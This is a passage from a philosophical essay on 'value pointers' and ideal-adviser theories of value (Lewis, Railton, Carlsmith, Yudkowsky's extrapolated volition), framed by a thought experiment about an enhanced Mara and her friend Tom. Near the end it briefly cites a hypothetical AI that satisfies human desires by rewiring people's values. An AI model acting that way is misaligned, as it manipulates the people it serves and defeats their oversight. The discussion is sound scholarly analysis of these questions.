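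This answer makes the fewest assumptions about Mara's mind. Whatever her words come to mean, she favours killing Tom and he opposes it. But Tom would also be in conflict with a tiger that wanted to eat him, and he wouldn't say the tiger was mistaken. He thinks Mara is mistaken, and a clash of attitudes is not enough to show that.

### Which "ought" should guide her?

Eklund thinks there is a harder problem than whether Mara and Tom disagree. Suppose Mara ought to spare Tom but ought* to kill him. "Ought*" has the same normative role as "ought" but refers to a different property. Mara knows both facts. Which fact should she act on?

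Tom can tell her that she ought to do what she ought to do, but it may be equally true that she ought* to do what she ought* to do. He can add that there are good reasons to go by "ought", but there may also be reasons* to go by "ought*". Each set of concepts supports its own use, and someone who relies on either set can know all the relevant truths. Eklund calls this an "alarming symmetry", a phrase borrowed from Tristram McPherson.

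The symmetry is a problem for what Eklund calls ardent realism, the view that reality itself favours some ways of acting over others. A realist who thinks only that some moral claims are objectively true can accept both ought-facts and ought*-facts without claiming that reality favours either. Eklund admits that "favours" is a metaphor, and it is hard to say what it stands for. If the favoured concepts are the ones we ought to use, Mara's may be the ones we ought* to use. If they are favoured because of some descriptive feature, such as naturalness, she can ask why that feature should decide what she does and propose a different one. An ardent realist could say that reality favours some concepts in a way nobody can express, but Eklund calls this "rather desperate".

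Ardent realists would be better off if every concept with the role of "ought" had to refer to the same property, because there could then be no "ought*" that shares the role but refers to a different property. Eklund's book argues that this is the only option they might be able to defend, though it faces serious difficulties. McPherson's *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity* (2018) replies that fixing reference by role does nothing to secure ardent realism, and that ardent realists can answer Eklund without it.

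Even if role fixes reference, Eklund expects a similar problem to return. A community might live by a system of concepts in which nothing straightforwardly corresponds to "ought". This may be a more realistic picture of Mara after she has merged with strangers and acquired concepts that Tom can't learn. Tom would like to ask which system she should use, but "should" belongs to his system, and Mara has no neutral word to replace it.

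Camil Golub, an expressivist, thinks Tom can still argue for his answer in the ordinary way. If "ought" and "ought*" compete, Tom can make a moral case that his claims are true and Mara's are false. If they don't compete, her concept is irrelevant to his question. Eklund asks why Tom's claims would be the true ones. If the answer is that the world makes them true, or that the role of "ought" does, any realist can give the same answer and faces the same objections. Tom should probably make his case anyway, because Mara may have kept enough of her old concepts to be persuaded by it.

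Clarke-Doane thinks that the question of what to do remains even after all the facts are in. An omniscient expert on meaning could tell Mara exactly what "ought" refers to, and she would still have to decide whether to act on it. He thinks this would be true even if every mind referred to the same property, so neither magnetism nor a shared role would settle what to do. If settling it takes a decision rather than more knowledge, that would explain why a question seems to remain once Mara knows what she ought to do and what she ought* to do. But then she could decide to kill Tom without making any factual mistake.

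The same conflict can arise within one life. Suppose Mara is offered an enhancement on Friday that would replace her "ought" with "ought*", and she can foresee that she would then kill Tom. By her present concept, she ought to refuse. If she accepts, she may later know that she ought* to have accepted and be glad she did. Foreseeing this on Friday gives her no reason to accept unless something she already cares about, or some fact that holds regardless of what she cares about, counts in favour of becoming that person.

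## What is a pointer to a value, and how could it reach values we do not yet understand?

On Friday, Mara could already care about something that only her later self will be able to describe. Similarly, you can leave your house to your eldest grandchild before you have any grandchildren. Your will may refer to one particular person even though you don't know the child's name or character, and your executor can find out later who it is. A value pointer picks out a value in the same way, by its relation to a person, a process or some examples.

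Suppose Mara writes a note on Friday telling her enhanced self how to treat Tom. She could write a list: keep your promises to him, don't lie to him, help him when he is ill. The list is clear, but it covers only what she has thought of, and she hasn't thought about which copy of her should keep a promise if there are two. She could instead write a pointer, such as "treat Tom as I would want to if I fully understood our situation". It covers every case, including the copies, but on Friday she can't say what it requires. The pointer also lets her later self correct Friday's mistakes, but that makes it easier for her later self to talk herself into something terrible.

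No single text seems to have introduced "pointer" in this sense, and usage is unsettled. *Ah Motiva 2* (2025) lists pointers, intuitions and partial concepts as ingredients of our current idea of value. The word also appears in work on AI alignment, the attempt to make machines pursue what people want them to. There it concerns how to direct a machine at the things people care about rather than at people's estimates of those things. The philosopher David Lewis developed a version of the idea without mentioning pointers or enhancement.

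### Lewis's definition of a value

Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, a paper he first published in 1989, starts from the rough idea that values are what we are disposed to value. For a single person S, his theory comes to this:

> x is a value for S if and only if S would be disposed to value x under ideal conditions of imaginative acquaintance.

*What Would Lewis Do?* (Nolan, 2021) explains that valuing something means desiring to desire it. A smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes he didn't doesn't value smoking, while someone who is bored by opera but wishes she loved it does value opera. The ideal conditions for telling whether you value something have to do with imagination. If all you know about having children is that your friends complain about lack of sleep, you are badly placed to tell whether you value it. You would do better if you could vividly imagine the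 whole experience.

Lewis calls his theory subjective because it analyses value in terms of our attitudes, but he denies that whatever we think about value is automatically true. The disposition to value something can exist without ever showing itself, just as a sugar lump is soluble even if it never gets wet. So something can be a value for you even if you have never heard of it, and you can be wrong about your own values.

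Bostrom uses this theory in "Transhumanist Values" to argue that people can explore posthuman ways of living without giving up their current values. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Something is a value for you if you would want to want it, supposing you were perfectly acquainted with it and thinking about it as clearly as possible.
2. You are not perfectly acquainted with posthuman ways of living, partly because you lack the faculties you would need.
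3. So there may be some that you would want to want under those conditions, even though you don't want them now and don't even want to want them.
4. Any that meet this condition are already values for you, because of dispositions you have now.

Suppose merged minds can feel a closeness that no human has felt. If Mara would want to want that closeness once she could fully imagine it, it is already one of her values on Friday, even though it sounds horrible to her. Bostrom concludes that the right way to favour human beings is to help us realise our ideals, some of which may lie beyond what our biology lets us experience.

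Bostrom claims only that some posthuman values may already be ours. With perfect acquaintance, Mara might equally find that merging is even worse than it sounds. The last step is also difficult because it depends on the dispositions she has now. Replacing a block of wood with sugar and dropping the sugar in water doesn't show that the wood was soluble. Similarly, if the enhancement that lets Mara imagine merging also changes what she is disposed to want, her later enthusiasm may be no evidence of her values on Friday. Bostrom therefore needs an improved Mara who knows much more but still has the relevant Friday dispositions, and it is hard to specify who that would be.

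Lewis was troubled by a similar difficulty. He says his theory doesn't quite imply that different things would have been values if our dispositions had been different, but that it comes "too close for comfort". One remedy is to say that values depend on the dispositions we actually have, whatever others we might have had. Mara can adapt this for her note by writing "what I, as I am on Friday, would want to want". Her dispositions can then change considerably without changing what the note refers to.

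### Could the improved judge be wrong?

Bertrand Russell suggested in 1897 that what is good is what we desire to desire. G. E. Moore replied in 1903 that we can sensibly ask whether what we desire to desire is good, so the two expressions can't mean the same thing. Pigden tells this history in *Desiring to Desire* and explains why Lewis could revive the definition. Moore had assumed that a correct definition would be obvious on reflection to everyone who speaks the language. If that were true, nobody could learn anything from a definition. Philosophers have largely given up the assumption.

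Pigden still thinks the definition is probably false, because we can conceive of ideal human beings valuing something bad. Martin Luther would have found it ridiculous to treat the desires of sinful humans as a guide to what is good. Lewis replied that critics need more than general talk of human depravity. They have to describe something specific that is a value even though we wouldn't be disposed to value it, or that isn't a value even though we would.

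In Pigden's science fiction example, aliens watch humans destroy other species and spread from planet to planet, and decide that the universe would be better without us. We can conceive that they are right, but even ideally placed humans would presumably go on wanting humanity to survive. Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, describes someone who cares about keeping her surroundings extremely clean and neat but doubts that this has much value. Svavarsdóttir concludes that Lewis hasn't shown that his theory captures our ordinary concept of value, though one could still propose it as an improvement on that concept.

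This dispute affects how Mara's pointer can fail. In football, the official score is whatever the referee decides, so he can't be wrong about it, but he can be wrong about whether the ball crossed the line. If Lewis's definition is correct, the improved Mara is like a referee deciding the score. Mara's later self might misread what the improved Mara would want, but there is no further fact about value for the improved Mara to get wrong. If Pigden is right, the improved Mara is like a referee judging whether the ball crossed the line. She is probably more reliable than Mara on Friday, but she could be mistaken even if everybody reads the note correctly.

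### What the note could name

Now suppose it is Saturday and there are two enhanced Maras. Both remember promising to help Tom, and both would rather be somewhere else. What they should do depends on what Mara wrote on Friday.

If she wrote "do what I would want to want if I understood all this", her dispositions on Friday determine the answer, and the Saturday Maras have to work out what it is. They are well placed to do this because they remember being her. But they are also tempted to assume that she shared their tastes, as people do when they are sure a dead relative would have approved of their plans.

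Mara might have pointed to someone she trusts by writing "do what my grandmother would do". In "Base Camp for Mt. Ethics", Bostrom lists such paragons of virtue among the ways people represent moral norms. He thinks they have some advantages over theories. A utilitarian theory may give no answer when the possible consequences are infinite, and a theory of duties may give none when the facts are uncertain, but a real person would still do something. We also know from experience that we can trust some people to choose decently in many situations. A good person might pay special attention to whoever is in front of her, but resist people who try to exploit this.

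The difficulty is finding out what the paragon would do. If Mara's grandmother is alive and has time to listen, Tom can phone and ask her, which gives him a check on the Maras that he wouldn't have if the note named only Mara. If she is dead, the Maras have to guess. Even if she is alive, she has never had a copy, and her good sense about promises may depend on circumstances that no longer hold.

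A third option is to name a procedure, such as "do whatever Tom and I would agree on after talking it over honestly". The result of the conversation fixes the answer, and whoever holds or simulates the conversation has to interpret it. The pointer misses if the procedure favours the better debater, which is likely when Mara can spend several subjective days preparing a reply to each of Tom's sentences. The procedure may also have no result. Bostrom's slight idealisation of a community's moral views is a procedure of this kind. If correcting plain factual errors would leave the community split into two roughly equal camps, he thinks there may be no fact about who is right.

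How far the imagined correction goes also matters. Bostrom supposes that the people who condemn you would change their minds if they reflected for a million years and became much cleverer. You would still get a bucket of filth poured over you today, so he thinks it is more useful for everyday purposes to track what people would think after a small correction. Mara needs a larger one that can deal with copies and merging, but the further the correction goes, the harder it is for Tom to check.

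She could also point with examples: "be the kind of friend Tom was when he drove all night to my father's hospital, and when he told me my business plan was hopeless". The target is whatever the examples have in common, but they have many things in common. In both cases Tom did something unpleasant for her sake, told her the truth and was a separate person from her. The Maras have to decide which similarities count. If they take separateness to be essential, they can't learn from the examples how to treat a friend they have merged with. They might also sort the examples using concepts that Mara didn't have on Friday, which raises the further problem of translating a value from one set of concepts into another.

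Lastly, she could write "do whatever is right". If there are moral facts, they then determine the answer, and Mara's and her grandmother's opinions matter only if those facts depend on them. This pointer could reach values that nobody has thought of and that no human would be disposed to value even under ideal conditions. But it doesn't help the Maras find those values, and it picks out nothing if there are no moral facts. If the Maras have come to use "right" with a different meaning, they may also take the note to be about something else.

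In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AI companies should have their models commit to following the true moral theory or, if there are no moral facts, a reasonable compromise between theories. Suppose that, after careful reflection, half of humanity would favour one theory of population ethics, 30% a second and 20% a third. Under this compromise, an AI would decide as if the three theories had seats in a parliament in those proportions. Mara could likewise write "do whatever is right, or if nothing is, do what my grandmother would do". But she needs a fallback that still refers to something when the first pointer doesn't, and her later self has to be able to tell when to switch.

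### Is it a fetish to care about whatever is right?

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith criticizes people who are motivated mainly by the desire to do whatever is right. He says good people care directly about honesty, justice, and the welfare of their families and friends, and that someone who cares about these things only because they are right has made a fetish of morality. Tom would like Mara to come on Saturday because she is fond of him. He would be less pleased to learn that she came only because helping him was right, and that she would have stayed home just as readily if it weren't.

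In Nolan's example of such a motive, a captain orders a soldier to climb a hill and plant a flag. She has never cared about flags on hills, but she does it because she wants to follow orders and believes that this is her order. A person who wants to do her duty, whatever it is, could act in the same way once she learned what it was. Nolan doesn't claim that all moral motivation is like this. The soldier's motive lets her pursue a new aim, which is what a value pointer needs, but it would also lead her to take the flag down if the captain changed his mind.

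Mara can have both motives. A nurse at the end of a long shift may feel nothing for a rude patient and still want to do right by him, and few people would call that a fetish. Mara's note is meant for a similar situation, in which she may no longer be fond of Tom, or her fondness may not tell her what to do. Smith's charge is much stronger against someone whose only moral motive is to do what is right. It also applies to some motives that don't involve the word "right". If Mara helps Tom only because an improved Mara would want her to, she is arguably more interested in herself than in him.

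The abstract motive can also lead to a more direct one. Something that began as a reliable means to a later reward can come to be valued for its own sake, which Bostrom calls "intrinsification." The change from duty to affection seems similar. Someone who visits a lonely neighbour because she thinks she ought to may end up looking forward to the visits.

Smith could reply that good people don't need the abstract motive even when they change their minds. In his contribution to *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989), he argues that someone who judges an action desirable either has some motive to do it or is irrational. So if Mara is rational and comes to believe that insects suffer and that this matters, she will be moved to avoid hurting them without a separate desire to do what is right. But this explains only what moves her after she has made the judgment. Before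 that, she needs a motive to ask whether she ought to care about things she doesn't yet care about. Fondness for Tom won't lead her to ask about insects, though a general concern to do what is right might. It is therefore hard to see how people could deliberately look for values they don't yet have without some motive of the kind Smith distrusts.

### Following a value without understanding it

Suppose a trustworthy friend tells Mara that eating meat is wrong, and Mara believes it without knowing why. Sarah McGrath observes that we find this odd, although we don't find it odd to take someone's word about a train time. On Alison Hills's account, Mara lacks moral understanding. Someone who understands why an action is wrong can explain it in her own words and work out what to say about similar cases. Mara can do neither, so Hills would say that when she avoids meat, her action lacks a kind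 of moral worth. When Mara writes a value pointer, she seems to adopt this kind of deference as a policy, because she commits herself to a value before she understands it.

Svavarsdóttir describes two reasons for asking whether something we care about has value. We may simply want the correct answer, in which case we should welcome an oracle who can supply it. Or the point may be to go through a certain exercise of thought and feeling, in which case the oracle is as unwelcome as someone who reveals the killer when you are on the first page of a thriller. She suggests that defenders of a theory like Lewis's should take the second view. On that view, Mara can't hand over the question of what to value to an improved self, because the point of asking is to go through the exercise herself.

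This is plausible when Mara is wondering whether to devote her life to painting, but less so when she is wondering whether to kill Tom. If she can't see what would be wrong with killing him and a reliable adviser tells her it would be very wrong, Tom hopes she will believe the adviser. He would not be consoled to learn that she had ignored the adviser and worked it out for herself. Hills's objection affects how much credit Mara deserves for sparing him, but it doesn't show that she should do anything else.

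Deference can also be a stage on the way to understanding. Parents tell a small child not to laugh at a boy who stammers, and she obeys for some time before she sees why. A pointer can work like this if it directs Mara's attention to something she later becomes able to understand. But Tom may never be able to follow Mara's reasons. If he adopts a value because Mara tells him an improved Tom would hold it, he has to rely permanently on her judgment and honesty. He can judge a doctor partly by whether her patients recover, but it is hard to think of a comparable test for Mara's moral advice, especially if she benefits when he takes it.

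People today might not take such advice. Bentham's Bulldog doubts they would believe an AI that told them surprising moral truths, since people generally give little weight to expert testimony on matters that aren't empirical. They might also believe it and not care. A pointer therefore works only if someone can find out where it leads and someone wants to follow it.

### Agreeing on the subject and caring about it

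Suppose a Saturday Mara says that Friday's Mara, if she had fully understood the situation, would have wanted to let Tom move house alone. Tom says she wouldn't. Either could be wrong, because they are arguing about the dispositions of one particular woman. Both have evidence about her, since Tom has known her for years and Saturday's Mara remembers being her. The pointer gives them a common subject even if they now mean different things by moral words such as "right", but they must still understand the words in the pointer in the same way.

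Tom and Mara can more easily lose their common subject if the pointer is "what we would want". Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, discusses what theories like Lewis's should say if people's dispositions don't converge. If Tom and Mara would want different things even under ideal conditions, there may be nothing that "we" would want. Nolan notes that, on Lewis's theory, someone who talks about what is valuable may in the limiting case be speaking only for himself. Tom and Mara would then each be right about their own values and have nothing to argue about. A pointer that names Friday's Mara avoids this problem, but it changes the subject from what Mara owes Tom to what she once would have valued.

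A pointer also can't make Saturday's Mara care about its target. Smith's 1989 paper uses Philippa Foot's example of an old rule of etiquette, that a letter written in the third person should be answered in the third person. You can know this rule and have no desire to follow it, which Smith describes as recognising a norm without embracing it. He thinks morality differs from etiquette in this respect, because he holds that our reasons for moral beliefs are also reasons to be morally motivated. But even if he is right, Saturday's Mara is moved only if she herself judges that she ought to help Tom. She might judge only that Friday's Mara would have wanted her to help him, as a historian can work out what a medieval oath required without feeling bound by it.

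Lewis's theory connects values with motives, but only within one person. If Mara's values on Friday are what she would then want to want, she is likely to have some motive to pursue them on Friday, at least if her circumstances are fairly close to ideal and her desires are coherent. On Saturday she has new desires, and perhaps new desires about which desires to have. She may admit that the note tells her to help Tom and still throw it away. A court can make an executor hand over the house to your eldest grandchild even if he dislikes the grandchild, but there may be nobody in Mara's town who can make her follow the note.

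## Whose improved judgment should a pointer to values name?

Suppose Mara keeps her note and wants to follow it by treating Tom as she would want to if she fully understood their situation. Many possible versions of her would fully understand it. One might have spent a century merged with strangers, and another might have stayed at home and read a great deal. Mara has to decide which version's judgment to follow before she can use the note.

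### An adviser who knows everything about you

In "Moral Realism" (1986), the philosopher Peter Railton gave an influential answer to the narrower question of what makes something good for a person. *Peter Railton's Naturalistic Reductionism* (2016) retells his example of Lonnie, a dehydrated traveller who can drink either milk or water. Water will make him feel better and milk worse, whatever he believes or wants. If Lonnie knew enough about his body, he would want the water.

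Railton turns this into a general definition, which *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes. It goes roughly like this:

1. Take an actual person, A.
2. Give A unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and full knowledge of A's own mind, body, circumstances and history. Call the result A+.
3. Ask A+ what it would want A to want, or to seek, if it were in A's actual position.
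4. Whatever A+ answers is good for A.

Rosati (1995) calls theories of this kind "Ideal Advisor" accounts. They are closely related to Lewis's theory, which relies on vivid imagination rather than complete knowledge.

The third step relies on A+'s advice to A because A+'s own tastes might not suit A. Mara+ knows how every novel ends, so she may not want to read one, but reading novels could still be good for Mara. Inferring what is good for Mara from what Mara+ wants for herself would be an example of what philosophers call the conditional fallacy. We commit it when we define something by what would be true under a certain condition and forget that meeting the condition would change the thing we wanted to know about. Railton avoids the fallacy by having A+ advise A the way a good ski instructor advises beginners, sending them to gentle slopes even though she loves steep ones.

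Mara+ advises on what is good for Mara, which might include killing Tom for the cure. Railton treats morality separately, identifying it with social rationality, which is roughly what would be rational if everyone's interests counted. So if Mara names an adviser in a note about Tom, she should ask for advice that considers his good as well as hers.

It is also unclear where the adviser's authority comes from. *Ideal Decisions* (2005) asks whether something is in my interests because my idealised self would choose it, or whether he would choose it because it is in my interests. If his choice determines my interests, we can ask why a hypothetical person's choice has that power. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, likewise argues that Railton's account either lacks normative force or is circular.

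### Can one mind hold every life?

To advise Mara on whether to merge, Mara+ has to know what it is like to live merged and to live apart. In 1994 David Sobel argued that nobody can evaluate certain lives without experiencing them, and that experiencing one life can leave you unable to experience another without bias. For example, forty years in a monastery would affect how someone experiences a life of parties. The most plausible solution Sobel found was amnesia, where the adviser lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and recovers all the memories at the end. But the person who recovers the memories has a particular character. If he still has the character of a monk, he will remember the parties without seeing what was good about them.

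Rosati doubts that such an adviser is possible. As Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her paper, it is easy to choose between liquorice and peach ice cream because eating one doesn't change your tastes. But choosing between a life spent noticing other people's feelings and a life spent ignoring them also means choosing whether to develop your sensitivity or lose it. You already have to be a certain sort of person to appreciate either life fully. An adviser who could appreciate both would be so changeable that it would have no personality of its own with which to prefer one.

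Norlin points out that this shows only that an ideal adviser is very hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. Mara's friends might build one by merging a monk with a partygoer. But what the merged mind preferred might depend on how they merged the two, and Mara could reasonably ask why its preferences should count as hers.

Even if one mind could hold all the facts, it would have to represent them in some way. Richard Brandt's version of the theory appeals to what you would want after "cognitive psychotherapy", which means confronting the relevant facts repeatedly and vividly. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, objects that the same facts can move people differently when they represent them differently, so there may be no single thing you would want once you knew them. A surgeon can tell you that nine patients in ten survive an operation or that one in ten dies. She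 could also show you a vivid film of the surgery or an equally vivid film of a patient walking home afterwards.

Velleman also discusses Brandt's example of a Harvard professor with a job offer in Los Angeles. The professor would prefer the new job if the thought of leaving Harvard didn't appal him, and cognitive psychotherapy might well extinguish that aversion. We couldn't tell from his new preference alone whether the therapy had cured him of snobbery or destroyed a loyalty he was right to have.

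Loeb (1995) argues that all such theories share this weakness, because they rely on the desires that information would cause a person to have. A fact can cause a desire without justifying it, much as coffee can make you cheerful without giving you a reason to be cheerful. Loeb grants that Railton's theory handles this better than Brandt's, but only by idealising the adviser so much that the adviser's wishes may no longer connect with the actual person's motives.

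Rosati has a similar worry. Suppose a woman freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser needs empathy to grasp how much this hurts them, but if she has no empathy herself, she may not care what an empathetic adviser wants for her. Norlin compares her to a man who hates chocolate and is told that a chocolate-obsessed version of himself wants him to order chocolate pie. Railton can answer the chocolate case, because a good adviser would know that the man hates chocolate. The tactless woman is a harder case, because her adviser may want her to become a different sort of person.

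An adviser with no human limits may not value things in a human way. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's remark that the limitations we idealise away "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Mara's promise to Tom means something partly because her Saturdays are limited. An adviser with unlimited time might understand this and still not feel why it matters.

One repair is to give the adviser less information. Norlin suggests defining full information as everything the person is capable of knowing, and thinks Rosati might accept such an account. Rosati writes of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free from emotional distress and aware of the available information. This adviser would be recognisably Mara, and could help with most questions about promises. But Mara can't know on Friday what merging is like, so the adviser can't help her with the question she wanted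 an adviser for. And once people can buy new mental capacities, it is no longer clear what they are "capable of knowing".

In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu proposes counting a person's ideals as part of her motivational system. If the tactless woman already wishes she were kinder, her empathetic adviser speaks for something she cares about. This seems right, and it suggests that Mara should name an adviser who has the qualities she already wants to have. The proposal doesn't help with someone who is content to be tactless.

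### Empathy first or reasoning first

Suppose Mara wants both more empathy and better reasoning, and writes "do what I would value after both". On Friday she believes that killing Tom would be wrong and that five deaths are worse than one. A cure made from Tom's brain would now save five strangers.

If she raises her empathy first, she feels for the first time everything Tom would lose. She sees him every day, and she becomes surer of the value of his life than of anything else. When her reasoning then improves, she notices that her two beliefs conflict. She keeps the firmer one and concludes that you can't justify killing a person by counting how many others it would save.

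If she improves her reasoning first, she notices the same conflict while neither belief is especially firm. She settles it with the simplest principle she can find, that every death counts equally, and gets used to thinking that way. When her empathy then increases, she imagines the five strangers as vividly as Tom, and she still kills him, though she grieves for him.

The two Maras now have the same knowledge, empathy and reasoning ability, but they disagree about whether to kill Tom. "What I would value after both" therefore refers to two different sets of values, just as "my next-door neighbour" refers to two people if you have one on each side.

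She could try to repair the note by specifying an order, but she would need a reason to prefer that order, and each later Mara is likely to recommend the one that produced her. She could raise both qualities together in small steps, which might narrow the gap, but she would still have to decide how much empathy to add for each increase in reasoning. Or she could do only what both Maras endorse. They both reject torturing Tom for fun, so the note would still forbid that, but it would no longer cover the cure.

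A good reasoner might also discover that her view depends on the order of her enhancements, and trust that view less. This is the best reply, because it uses one improvement to correct for the other. But it gives each Mara a reason to doubt herself and no guidance on what to believe instead. Nobody knows how often the order would affect her view, or whether further thought would remove the effect. If there is a fact about what she ought to do, at least one of the Maras is wrong, and the order of enhancement is just one more source of error. The problem is worse for a theory on which the improved judgment *makes* something valuable, because such a theory gives two answers to the same question.

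### Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, starts with a person's present way of making decisions and asks where it would lead if it were improved. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* lists three improvements: knowing more facts, considering more arguments, and understanding oneself better, perhaps with more self-control. We already make small guesses about what people would want if they knew more. If a friend asks for orange juice and you find only lemonade in the fridge, you bring the lemonade because you think he would want it if he knew there was no orange juice.

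On this view, when Mara asks on Friday what is right, she is asking what the process would produce if it started from her mind as it is on Friday. She can be wrong about that, as she can be wrong about how many apples are on a table. She also can't change the answer by changing herself. If she takes a pill that makes her want to murder children, murdering them doesn't become right, just as a pill that made her miscount the apples wouldn't change how many there are.

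In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed giving a version of this goal to the first AI that could improve itself far beyond human ability. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) reports that the AI would pursue what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It would act on the wishes on which people converged. Muehlhauser and Helm like the proposal because it allows for moral progress, but they ask which method of extrapolation to use and why. They think the part about growing up together is especially vulnerable. If Tom had grown up among minds that merge, he might agree with Mara about everything but have very little in common with the actual Tom.

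The three directions of improvement could also come in different orders. A clause in Yudkowsky's formula might settle the order, since it says our wishes should be extrapolated in the way we wish. The choice of method then depends partly on people's own attitudes, which leads to further difficulties.

### Carlsmith on choosing the improvement

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being shows him its favourite world, in which patterns of light bounce between tiny mirrors and compute something he has no concept for. It tells him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Either it has seen something precious that he can't, or it has gone badly wrong while becoming so intelligent.

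His more ordinary example is a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. After reading it, she would say that it had opened her eyes, but beforehand she may regard it as brainwashing. To decide whether her improved self should have read it, we need to know which changes count as improvements, and Carlsmith considers three ways of finding out.

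Giving everyone full information would probably not let us choose without consulting the person's attitudes. If the facts you know now can't settle what to want for its own sake, it is hard to see how the rest could. A fully informed Mara would still have to decide whether to trust a simple principle or a strong intuition about Tom.

We could instead use the improvements she actually favours. But she may be torn between several, and she could make a mistake. Some people would choose a process that locked in their present beliefs and stopped them learning anything that might change their minds. If their actual preferences determine which improvements count, we can't say they chose badly.

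The remaining option is to use the improvements Mara would favour if she were improved, which is circular. Some processes would lead her to approve of them, but that test is too easy to pass. Someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips may well be grateful for the brainwashing. Adding more checks doesn't obviously help, because we can always ask for another. If ten copies of Mara think for a thousand years, we could still ask for a hundred copies, or a million years.

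Carlsmith considers being relaxed about disagreement among his possible improved selves. Even if they disagree about a great deal, hardly any of them will want to eat as many bricks as possible, so he can still say that a life of eating bricks would be a mistake. The two Maras also agree on a lot, but Tom can't be relaxed about their disagreement, because it is about whether he lives.

Carlsmith himself concludes that improved selves are advisers we may choose to trust, and that none has final authority. He imagines a civilisation of copies of himself exploring what there is to know. He would defer to them readily at first, and less readily as they became harder to understand. If his idealised self turned out to be a villain, he could reject it. This view explains well how people use imagined advisers in practice. It also makes the two Maras no more puzzling than two good doctors who disagree.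 But somebody still has to choose between them, and Carlsmith admits that he hasn't worked out how to keep that choice from being arbitrary.

### How far should the improvement go?

If we trust an adviser less the stranger it becomes, there is a case for choosing one much like us. Bostrom does this for whole communities. He thinks a community's moral norms are the rules that would describe its members' pattern of praise and blame if that pattern were slightly idealised, rather than the exact pattern or the rules members would state. Grammar is similar, since English has rules even though its speakers make mistakes and often can't say what the rules are.

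He calls how far the imagined correction goes the "extrapolation distance", and has two reasons for keeping it short. A slightly tidied pattern is simpler than the real one, so it is easier to use for predicting how people will react. People who are blamed can also often bring about a small correction themselves. If Mara's neighbours condemn her for missing Tom's move when she was in hospital that day, she can tell them. Mara can feel obliged to do something she expects to make her unpopular, because her sense of obligation tracks the corrected pattern and her popularity depends on the actual one.

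Communities can sit inside larger ones, each with its own norms. At the top, Bostrom imagines a "cosmic host", whoever has the most influence over the whole of existence, such as galactic civilisations, superintelligences or a divine being. Its norms might lie at a very long extrapolation distance from us, but they might be close to its own behaviour, because the host may have done the thinking that humans can only imagine doing.

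Bostrom compares us to a worker whose junior manager answers to a senior one. The worker should pay attention to the senior manager's wishes, even if only the junior manager can affect him directly. Bostrom guesses that the host's norms would favour cooperation and modesty, and would forbid harming things the host cares about. He offers all this as conjecture, and there is no evidence that a host exists. The worker's reason is largely prudential, so it explains why Mara might obey the host's norms but not why those norms would be right. Bostrom doubts, though, that morality is sharply separate from law and custom.

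For Mara's note, the host has the same drawback as the galaxy-sized Carlsmith. Tom can ask his neighbours what they would think if they knew that Mara had been in hospital, but he can't check her claim that distant civilisations would approve of killing him.

### When the follower can change the judge

So far Mara has tried to work out the verdict of a fixed judge, but she may also be able to change the judge. Suppose her note says "do whatever Tom would want once he understood the situation", and she offers to explain the situation to him. She knows that his final views will depend on what he learns first, so she picks the order that leads him to volunteer his brain. Everything she teaches him is true, and she can say that she followed the note.

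Muehlhauser and Helm describe an extreme version, in which an AI with the goal of satisfying human desires might do better by rewiring people to be content lying quietly on the ground than by building a world that suited their existing desires. They quote David Chalmers's warning against a machine that makes sure "our values are fulfilled by changing our values".

Groups can do something similar without any rewiring. Bostrom calls it "norm invasion" when part of a group adopts a norm and spreads it by blaming people who don't comply. He adds that powerful people have more say over which norms develop. If right and wrong in Mara's town depend on what slightly better-informed townspeople would blame people for, a thousand persuasive copies of Mara might be able to change what is right there. Bostrom recognises that his account may seem to favour the strong, but he replies that norms protecting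 the weak can still develop, for instance because one powerful faction needs ordinary people's support against another.

A choice can change the person who judges it, even if nobody is scheming to change them. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist imagines someone who will prefer being single if she marries and being married if she stays single. She can't use her preferences to decide which is better for her, because they depend on which she chooses. Similarly, if Mara would regret merging once she had merged, and would regret staying separate if she didn't merge, she can't choose by the rule "do what I will be glad of".

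One remedy is for the note to name Tom as he is on Friday, just as Mara could name her own Friday dispositions. She would then gain nothing by influencing him on Saturday. This need not fix his current opinions in place. In Arbital's example, ancient Greeks telling a superintelligence what to aim for might have asked for glorious deaths in battle, but they could instead have asked for whatever they would come to favour after hearing more arguments. But nobody can question Friday's Tom on Saturday, so Mara would have to model him, and she could cheat. The note would also exclude any good reasons he later found for changing his mind, unless his Friday self would have accepted them too.

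Another remedy is to allow persuasion but rule out manipulation. Carlsmith considers a test that tells us to distrust an influence if it would have worked whatever its content. A drug that makes Tom believe the next thing he hears fails this test. But so does the process by which people come to love their home towns, since they would have loved other towns if they had grown up there. Mara's lessons might well pass, because they work through their content, and she has only chosen their order.

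Separating the roles would probably help more. English law voids a gift in a will to anyone who witnesses the signing, which gives witnesses less reason to pressure the person making the will. Tom could likewise insist that someone who doesn't need the cure choose what he learns and in what order, and also report his decision. But if Mara can persuade Tom to give up his brain, she may be able to persuade whoever he appoints.

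## Can a value be translated when a mind changes its concepts?

Suppose Mara's note says "take care of Tom's soul". On Friday she believes people have souls, and she cares more about Tom's than about his comfort. After her enhancement she understands his brain in complete detail and finds no soul there. She still wants to follow the note, but she can't tell what that would involve.

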